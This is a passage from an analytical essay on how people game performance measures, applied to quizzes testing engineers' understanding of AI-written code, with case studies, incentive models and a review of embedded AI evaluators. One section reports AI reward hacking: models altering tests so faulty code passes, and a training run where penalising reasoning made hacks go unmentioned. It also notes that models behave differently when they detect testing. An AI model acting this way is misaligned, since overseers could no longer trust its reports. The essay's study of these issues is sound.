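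Average score = (0.75 × 50%) + (0.25 × 100%) = 62.5%

The false increase of 12.5 points is nearly as large as the difference that Shen and Tamkin measured in the main trial.

The researchers solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens. The recordings showed nobody in the no-AI group using AI for the tasks and no participant using it for the quiz, though they would not have shown someone consulting a phone.

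In the third pilot, the recordings also showed participants scrolling back and forth between questions, because the code in one question gave clues to the answer to another. This broke no rule, but it meant that their scores partly reflected skill at taking the quiz. Shen and Tamkin split the quiz across several pages so that no question gave clues to another on the same page.

A fourth pilot showed that the comparison was flawed, because many people without AI got stuck on basic Python unrelated to Trio. Only 60% of the group without AI finished both tasks, compared with 90% of the group with AI. The researchers added syntax hints for the main trial, where the gap in quiz scores, measured in standard deviations, was less than half as large. The pilot had only 20 people, so chance could explain part of the change. Still, it took four pilots and five versions of the quiz to produce a fair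 test of one small library. A company that wanted a new quiz for every change to its code would have to do without that preparation.

### A quiz before every merge

A company might require engineers to pass a quiz before they merge an AI-written change into the main version of a program. The engineer responsible would answer five questions about the change and write a short explanation. A colleague would read the answers, the explanation and the code, and then approve the merge.

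Each month the engineers propose 100 changes and understand 60 of them. The quiz works well at first, because engineers pass it for all 60 changes they understand and for only four of the other 40. Their behaviour then changes in four steps.

Engineers begin by learning the company's 30 stock questions, such as which function the change calls first or what happens if an input is empty. Within a few months, they know where to look for each answer, and they pass the quiz for 20 of the 40 changes they don't understand. An AI system could write new questions for each change, but if the same system wrote the code, the quiz might also leave out a case the system had overlooked in the code.

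Next, they steer the quiz towards easy components. One change might alter both a button's wording and how the program calculates refunds. The company reasonably assumes that engineers know the change best, so it lets them choose which component the quiz covers, and those with a deadline choose the button. They now pass for 30 of the 40. The company could prevent this by selecting the component at random or always including the one whose failure would do the most harm.

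Engineers then start having an AI assistant answer the questions and draft the explanation, and they pass the quiz for all 100 changes. As in the accounting firms' internal exams, a correct answer looks the same whoever produced it. The pilots suggest that a warning would not be enough to stop this, especially when failing a quiz delays an engineer's work.

Finally, the colleagues stop reading the code, which they used to study closely. Every change now comes with full marks and a clear explanation, so they approve it as a formality. The engineers notice that nobody asks them difficult questions any more, so they spend less time on the code themselves and now understand only 20 of the 100 changes.

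| | Changes understood | Quizzes passed | Share of passes backed by understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rule begins | 60 | 64 | 94% |
| After engineers learn the questions | 60 | 80 | 75% |
| After they choose easy components | 60 | 90 | 67% |
| After AI drafts the answers | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| After colleagues stop reading | 20 | 100 | 20% |

The numbers are invented, and a real company might notice the problem sooner or never reach the last row. In the first three steps, the quiz loses its value as evidence but does no other harm. In the fourth, the good results lead people to stop doing the work the quiz was supposed to check, which is the damage Campbell's law predicts.

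The company could find out by choosing ten merged changes at random and asking the engineers responsible to explain them in person, without AI. It should expect about two good explanations in the case shown in the last row, and nine or ten in the first, where nearly all the engineers who passed had understood their changes.

The rule also depends on knowing which changes AI wrote. Chan and colleagues mention that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has proposed a standard for labelling AI-generated code. Such labels would help, but an engineer could retype the code to avoid the quiz. Nine people in Shen and Tamkin's trial retyped the assistant's code without that incentive, and a labelling system might have recorded the retyped code as human work.

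### When training hides what an AI system did

AI models, as well as people, can distort a measure. Developers train models by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, and a model can learn to earn the reward in ways the developers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model might change a test so that faulty code passes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and engineers can read it to see how the model reached its result.

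*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for such shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the detailed results from Google's safety report.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of its solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
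| Hacks that the reasoning did not mention, at the start | 11.2% |
| Hacks that the reasoning did not mention, at the end | 36.4% |

Someone judging the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was taking far fewer shortcuts, but its solutions indicated slightly more. The reasoning had been a fairly good indicator until the training penalty affected it, as Goodhart's law would predict. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

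The run was small and not part of any product, so the percentages do not describe Google's released models. Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

An account of AI-written code may look clear and complete but omit the most important fact about the code. If a quiz were based on that account, an engineer could answer every question correctly without knowing that the model had altered a test.

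A company could unintentionally make this worse by training its coding model to produce changes that engineers can quickly pass the merge quiz on. Training would favour explanations that are easy to answer questions about, whether or not they are complete. Nobody has shown that this happens with comprehension quizzes, but the Google run makes it a reasonable concern. The simplest precaution would be to keep quiz results and reviewers' approvals out of the model's training, although approvals are an obvious source of data on what good code looks like.

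Tests of the AI systems themselves have a related weakness. Chan and colleagues note that the most advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. They also propose an exercise in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments and records how often its oversight catches the attempt. The instruction removes doubt about whether the model will attempt sabotage, but the result measures the whole oversight system, so a company whose monitoring software caught 95% of attempts would learn little about what its engineers understood.

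### Do engineers need to understand every line?

Some evidence supports a more hopeful view, that AI systems can teach engineers about the code the systems write. Engineers who inherit a colleague's code often can't ask why it looks the way it does, but they can ask an AI assistant about its code at any time. The two people in the trial who had the assistant write their code and then asked it questions averaged 86%, the highest score of any group. Shen and Tamkin also note that ChatGPT and Claude Code offer modes designed to help people learn.

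Two people are too few to prove much, and all the participants chose their own approach. A better trial would randomly assign some engineers to question the assistant about its code before an unaided quiz. If they did better than engineers who only received the code, a company could reasonably encourage AI explanations while people study a change and ban them during the test. But the explanations would have to be accurate, because an engineer could learn a false one as thoroughly as a true one.

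A more basic objection is that companies should not test detailed knowledge of code at all. This objection builds on Chan and colleagues' comparison with high-level programming languages. Most programmers never read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code, and nobody considers them incompetent for this. Toner and colleagues report that some observers regard the use of AI in research as mundane.

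The comparison between AI systems and compilers is only partly convincing. A programming language has precise rules, and a compiler is supposed to preserve exactly what the programmer wrote, although Chan and colleagues note that compilers have rare bugs that can cause subtle problems. An English request to "make the payments page faster" leaves many choices open. An AI system might store prices for an hour instead of looking them up each time, which would make the page faster but occasionally charge a customer the wrong amount. The engineer can oversee this change without knowing every line, but needs to know that the AI system made that choice.

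A sensible quiz would therefore ask what the change is supposed to do, which choices the AI system made, how anyone would notice a failure and how to undo the change. Shen and Tamkin similarly expect remembering syntax to matter less than designing systems, and they consider debugging, reading code and understanding concepts important for supervising AI. Their quiz contained no questions on writing code, and the AI group still scored lower, so the objection does not explain their result.

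How much engineers need to understand also depends on how reliable the AI system is. Chan and colleagues accept that people might need to do less oversight if AI systems made fewer errors than humans. A company could investigate this by randomly assigning some low-risk changes to careful human review and others to automated tests alone, then counting the serious faults that appeared over the following months. If the two groups had similar fault rates, reading those changes closely would be hard to justify.

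Serious faults may be too rare for a small experiment to show whether human review prevents them. If one in 1,000 carefully reviewed changes contained a serious fault and the rate doubled without human review, a company would need more than 20,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large AI developer might merge that many, but most companies would have to decide without such evidence how much their engineers need to understand.

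## What the cases share, where they differ and which countermeasures worked

People gamed the measure in all eight cases, but in different ways, and the organisations' countermeasures had very different results.

| Case and measure | Record-keeper | Stakes | Gaming | Discovery | Change and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School tests: scores and passes | The state; teachers for New York's Regents exams | School ratings, diplomas | Lessons aimed at predictable questions; marks raised at the pass line | Second tests; analysis of statewide scores | A ban on re-marking and central marking ended the raised marks; audit questions gave mixed results |
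| English health targets: waits and response times | The trusts | Star ratings, managers' jobs | Altered times, reclassified calls, patients left off lists | Inspectors' analysis, audits, whistle-blowers | Spot checks, later locked software; some trusts reoffended, but real waits fell |
| Police: counts of serious crime | Officers and supervisors | Commanders' standing | Downgraded and unrecorded crimes | Secret recordings, surveys, inspections | Discipline, tighter control of edits; effect unknown |
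| Nuclear crews: exam scores | Training units | Promotion, qualification | Texted answers, a stolen file | A drug inquiry, a sailor's report | Pass-fail grades, simulators, safer exams; effect on cheating unknown |
| Accounting firms: exam passes | Training software | Pay, permission to audit | Shared answers, edited pass marks, AI assistants | Whistle-blowers, regulators, monitoring | Fines, warnings and monitoring; cheating continued after warnings |
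| Security training: completion and click rates | Employers' and suppliers' software | Compliance, reports to the board | Unread lessons, filters for test emails | Timers in a field study, online posts | Difficulty ratings, which rank lures only roughly |
| Surgical checklists: completed items | A nurse on the team | Public compliance rates, some payments | Ticks for checks nobody made | Observers, video | Coaching and redesign greatly increased real use at some hospitals |
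| AI-written code: quiz scores in a trial | The researchers' platform | Probably none | AI use by people barred from it | Logs of copying and pasting | Screen recording; researchers then saw no banned AI use |

These cases are not a random sample. Each one became public because somebody discovered the gaming, so we can't tell from the table how often gaming goes unnoticed.

### When people keep the records that judge them

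People who record their own results should find it easier to game them, and the clearest evidence comes from New York's Regents exams. Schools that still marked their own exams kept raising some papers from just below the pass mark to a pass, even though re-marking was banned. Central marking almost ended the practice at other schools under the same ban, so the difference probably came from who did the marking.

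Ambulance trusts, police supervisors and operating-room nurses also kept the records that others used to judge them, and in each case some records looked better than the work. The nuclear crews do not fit this pattern, because they learned the answers instead of altering their scores. The coding trial and most of the cheating at accounting firms do not fit it either, because software recorded the results. Scores on New York's tests for younger pupils also became inflated, even though the tests were marked centrally.

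Having outsiders keep a record can prevent the people it judges from falsifying it, but they can still change what goes into it. *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (Figlio, 2005) found that schools influenced who sat the test. The study compared 41,803 incidents in which a school had suspended two pupils with known earlier scores. Schools punished low scorers more harshly than high scorers throughout the year, but the gap grew substantially around the test dates, and only in the grades that took the test. Suspending a weak pupil on test day raises the school's average without falsifying any scores.

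### Gaming near a threshold

In schools and hospitals, gaming clustered around a threshold, such as a mark of 65 or a response time of eight minutes. The threshold for New York's police was the $1,000 that separates grand larceny from lesser theft, and for most auditors it was the pass mark.

The missile officers are an exception, because most of them could have passed honestly but cheated to reach 100%. Hospitals wanted every checklist complete, and police commanders wanted a lower crime total than last year's. If a perfect score and last year's total counted as thresholds, so would any result that people want. It is more useful to ask where a small improvement brings the largest reward. An employer can work this out before introducing a metric by listing what a person would gain from one more point at each score.

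A cluster of results at a threshold does not prove gaming, since doctors in English emergency departments made some real decisions sooner to meet the four-hour target.

### How the gaming came to light

The Air Force found its cheats by accident. Informants exposed the naval instructors, the cheating at two accounting firms and the manipulation in a Brooklyn police precinct. In other cases, the problem showed up in independent data, such as a low-stakes national test for American pupils, victims' original reports to the English police and video from a Danish operating room.

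Ambulance times and Regents marks are exceptions, because investigators found the manipulation in the distribution of the results. A company with 50 engineers would have far too few results for that method. KPMG Australia's monitoring and the coding trial's logs fall in between, because they recorded how people took the test as well as how they scored.

This pattern may partly reflect which cases become famous, since a whistle-blower is more likely to make headlines than a statistician who corrects a suspicious figure. Still, informants and independent data exposed gaming in such different organisations that a company would be unwise to rely on its scores alone.

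People can distort a measure out of convenience or sympathy, not only because the stakes are high. People in the coding pilots used banned AI although a better score probably earned them nothing, and New York's teachers raised marks whether or not their school could earn a bonus.

### Which changes had measurable effects

Central marking and screen recording had the best results, and both removed the opportunity to cheat. Coaching also led some surgical teams to use their checklist properly, although nobody measured whether patients benefited.

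Warnings were much less effective. Auditors at EY kept sharing answer keys after a warning, and in the coding pilots there was still far too much cheating for a fair test even with stricter warnings. Exposure did not reform every ambulance trust either.

Other remedies change what people gain from gaming, as pass-fail grading does, or what they can predict, as unfamiliar audit questions do. The cases provide little evidence on how well either works, but economists have studied the reasoning behind both.

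### Rewarding only part of a job

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom set out to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well. In earlier models, the worker usually had a single task, so a bonus could only encourage more work, though it made pay depend partly on luck. In their model, the worker has several tasks that compete for attention. One of their examples was the dispute over paying teachers by test scores, which critics feared would make teachers neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

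In their model, an employer pays

wage = *αx* + *β*

where *x* is measured performance, including some random error, *α* is the strength of the reward and *β* is fixed pay. The worker divides time between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and an hour of either is equally tiring. The worker will happily do a certain number of hours without any bonus. The unmeasured task is essential, so the employer gets nothing of value if the worker neglects it completely.

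With a fixed wage (*α* = 0), the worker works those hours and is willing to divide them as the employer asks. Any positive bonus makes the measured task more rewarding per hour, so the worker abandons the unmeasured one. The best bonus is therefore zero, however accurate the measure is.

This all-or-nothing result depends on the two kinds of work being interchangeable for the worker. The effect is more gradual if people find a mixture less tiring. Suppose an engineer spends *q* hours a week on quiz topics and *u* hours finding out how the rest of an AI-built system behaves, which nobody measures. The company pays a bonus of *b* for each hour's worth of improvement in the quiz score. In arbitrary units, the engineer's weekly payoff is

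*bq* + 12(*q* + *u*) − (*q*² + *u*² + *qu*)

The middle term is the satisfaction of learning, and the part subtracted is tiredness. Setting the derivatives with respect to *q* and *u* to zero gives the engineer's best choice:

*q* = 4 + 2*b*/3 and *u* = 4 − *b*/3

Suppose also that the company needs both kinds of knowledge, so their value to it, before it pays the bonus, is *q* × *u*.

| Bonus | Hours on quiz topics | Hours on the rest of the system | Value to the company |
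|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps a little because the engineer studies more in total. A large bonus destroys the value of the work, even though the quiz score rises with each row.

The result reverses if preparing for the quiz makes the other work easier, perhaps by teaching engineers to read the system's logs. The tiredness term then becomes *q*² + *u*² − *qu*. Changing the 12 to 4 keeps the engineer's starting point at four hours of each, and the unmeasured work becomes *u* = 4 + *b*/3. A bonus of 6 raises quiz study to eight hours and wider study to six. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly find that rewarding a measured task is more worthwhile when it complements the unmeasured one.

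The argument for fixed pay also fails if people won't do the unmeasured work without a reward. If engineers dislike studying, removing their quiz bonus would leave the company with neither kind of knowledge. If the company can measure the neglected work another way, it can reward both kinds of work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two further remedies. An employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and strengthen incentives only in the first. This suits oversight poorly, because a reviewer needs the wider understanding that would be left to the second job. An employer can also reduce the rewards for activities that compete with the unmeasured work. If engineers earn a bonus for every change they merge, each hour of study costs them money, and ending that bonus might improve their understanding more than a better quiz would.

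### Announcing or hiding what a test will cover

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares exams with efforts to stop speeding. Suppose police can watch only a tenth of the roads. If they announce which tenth, drivers slow down there and nowhere else. If they keep it secret, drivers face a small risk everywhere. That risk slows everyone down if the fine is large enough, but with a smaller fine nobody slows down, and the police would do better to announce which roads they are watching.

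The same reasoning applies to a quiz that covers only 20 of a system's 100 components. Suppose each correct answer is worth 10 units to an engineer, and learning a component takes effort equal to 1 unit for a fast learner and 4 for a slow learner. If the company keeps secret which components are on the quiz, each has a 20% chance of appearing, so learning it brings an expected reward of only 2 units.

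| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Company announces the 20 components | Learns 20 | Learns 20 |
| Company draws them in secret | Learns 100 | Learns none |

Lazear concludes that people who find learning hard should know exactly what the test requires, while a vaguer standard works better for more able people. Most companies employ both kinds of people, so one compromise would be to announce a core that everyone must know, such as how to shut the system down, and draw the remaining questions at random.

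Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a different kind of secrecy, in which an employer measures every task but hides how much each will count. They extend Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to a worker who finds one of two tasks easier, and only the worker knows which one. The employer wants a balance of the two tasks.

The employer could offer a choice of contracts, each paying more for one of the tasks. This fails because a contract that pays extra for the task one worker finds harder is even more attractive to someone who finds that task easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no choice of contracts with published, fixed rates can make both kinds of worker do both tasks. The employer can achieve this by choosing randomly between two pay formulas. Cautious workers then do some of each task because they don't know which will earn the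 higher rate.

Workers dislike that uncertainty, so the employer has to compensate them for it. Published rates are better if workers know no more than the employer about which task they find easier, if they aren't worried enough about risk to spread their effort, or if the employer has little need for balance between the tasks. Hidden rates do best when, for example, workers only slightly prefer one task, or when they strongly dislike risk and the employer can measure performance accurately.

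### How much checking would make bluffing unprofitable?

The same calculation of risk and reward applies to an engineer who bluffs by approving an AI-written change without understanding it. Suppose this saves two hours. The company questions engineers about a random share of approvals, and its auditors detect 80% of the bluffs they check. An engineer who fails loses time to retraining, so

Gain from a bluff = 2 − (share checked × 0.8 × hours lost)

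| Share of approvals checked | Gain with a 10-hour penalty | Gain with a 50-hour penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.84 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 5% | 1.6 hours | 0 |
| 10% | 1.2 hours | −2 hours |
| 25% | 0 | −8 hours |

If the penalty is five times as large, the company can check a fifth as many approvals and deter engineers equally well, provided auditors make no mistakes. But suppose engineers understand 2,000 of the changes they approve in a year, and auditors wrongly fail 5% of those they check. Checking 25% would mean 500 audits and 25 unjust penalties of 10 hours each, while checking 5% would mean 100 audits and five unjust penalties of 50 hours each. Honest engineers lose 250 hours either way, but the larger penalty concentrates the loss on five of them. These mistakes also weaken the deterrent slightly, because honest engineers can fail too.

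If the company can check only 3% of approvals, bluffing remains worthwhile all year, even with the 50-hour penalty. In *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) show that police trying to minimise crime may do best with short, random periods of intense surveillance. The company could similarly check 6% of approvals in half the weeks, chosen at random, and announce each period as it begins. Bluffing would then be worthwhile only in the other weeks.

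Random checks can be unfair even when auditors make no mistakes, since one person may face three in a year while a colleague faces none. They are also stressful. The missile officers stopped treating monthly tests as practice once every result could affect their careers. A surprise audit with a heavy penalty could have the same effect on engineers.

A company that keeps its test questions secret can't explain every wrong answer, and staff learn little from the test without explanations. Secrecy also makes a leak more valuable, as it did with the naval exams and the list of planned KPMG inspections. A company can avoid leaks of that kind by choosing which approvals to audit only after the engineers have made them.

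### Evaluators inside AI companies

Independent examiners would take control of the measurement away from the company. In 2026 two AI developers let outsiders work inside their offices, though mainly to assess models and safety practices. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators use company equipment and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

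A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce, another AI research organisation, has agreed to spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The fourth, Goodfire, analyses the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

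OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics thought the programme fell short. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the company must be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

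The assessors also face limits on what they can publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

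These restrictions would seriously hinder efforts to measure comprehension, because the most direct way to find out whether engineers understand a system is to ask them. An assessor who learned in conversation that nobody on a team could explain a training run might need OpenAI's confirmation to report it. None of the four OpenAI assessments is designed to test what staff understand. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. Closing it would be little help if the company's own understanding had declined.

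METR's earlier work at Anthropic suggests what outsiders can add. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the assessment estimated that improvement on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and explain how the redactions affected them.

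METR's access also gave the public a better picture than Anthropic's own report had. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Readers of the public report could not have known the estimate was so close to two. This is not evidence that Anthropic manipulated the figure, because the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

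*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and METR is at Anthropic by invitation. This is a strong objection to relying on METR alone, but legal authority isn't sufficient either. KPMG Netherlands twice told a regulator with the power to fine it that there were no signs of answer sharing.

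*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for escalating concerns. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI's principles include time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw, but after a comprehension check it would give staff time to study, so the report should state how they did on the day of the check.

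### Measuring without consequences

Researchers trusted the national assessment of American pupils partly because its results had no consequences for schools or teachers. A company could also attach no consequences to a comprehension metric, but managers might then ignore it. Few English ambulance trusts, for example, met the eight-minute target until it counted towards their star ratings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that outside assessors' work "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions.

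A company can act on a result without rewarding or punishing the person who produced it, as in Bodkin and colleagues' proposal to pause releases after a failed audit. An anonymous group score would further weaken the individual's motive to cheat. If 50 engineers take a quiz and only the average matters, someone who cheats to raise their own score from 40% to 100% lifts the average by 1.2 points, which will rarely change a decision. A manager who coaches all 50 could easily change the decision, so managers should not see the questions beforehand.

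The more often a company acts on the group score, the more reason teams have to prepare for it. If every five-point fall delayed a release, managers would soon schedule revision sessions on likely questions. The company could instead use a low score only as a reason to investigate, and decide about the release after asking engineers to explain the system in person. It would also have to investigate some high-scoring teams at random, because otherwise teams could avoid the interviews by scoring well.
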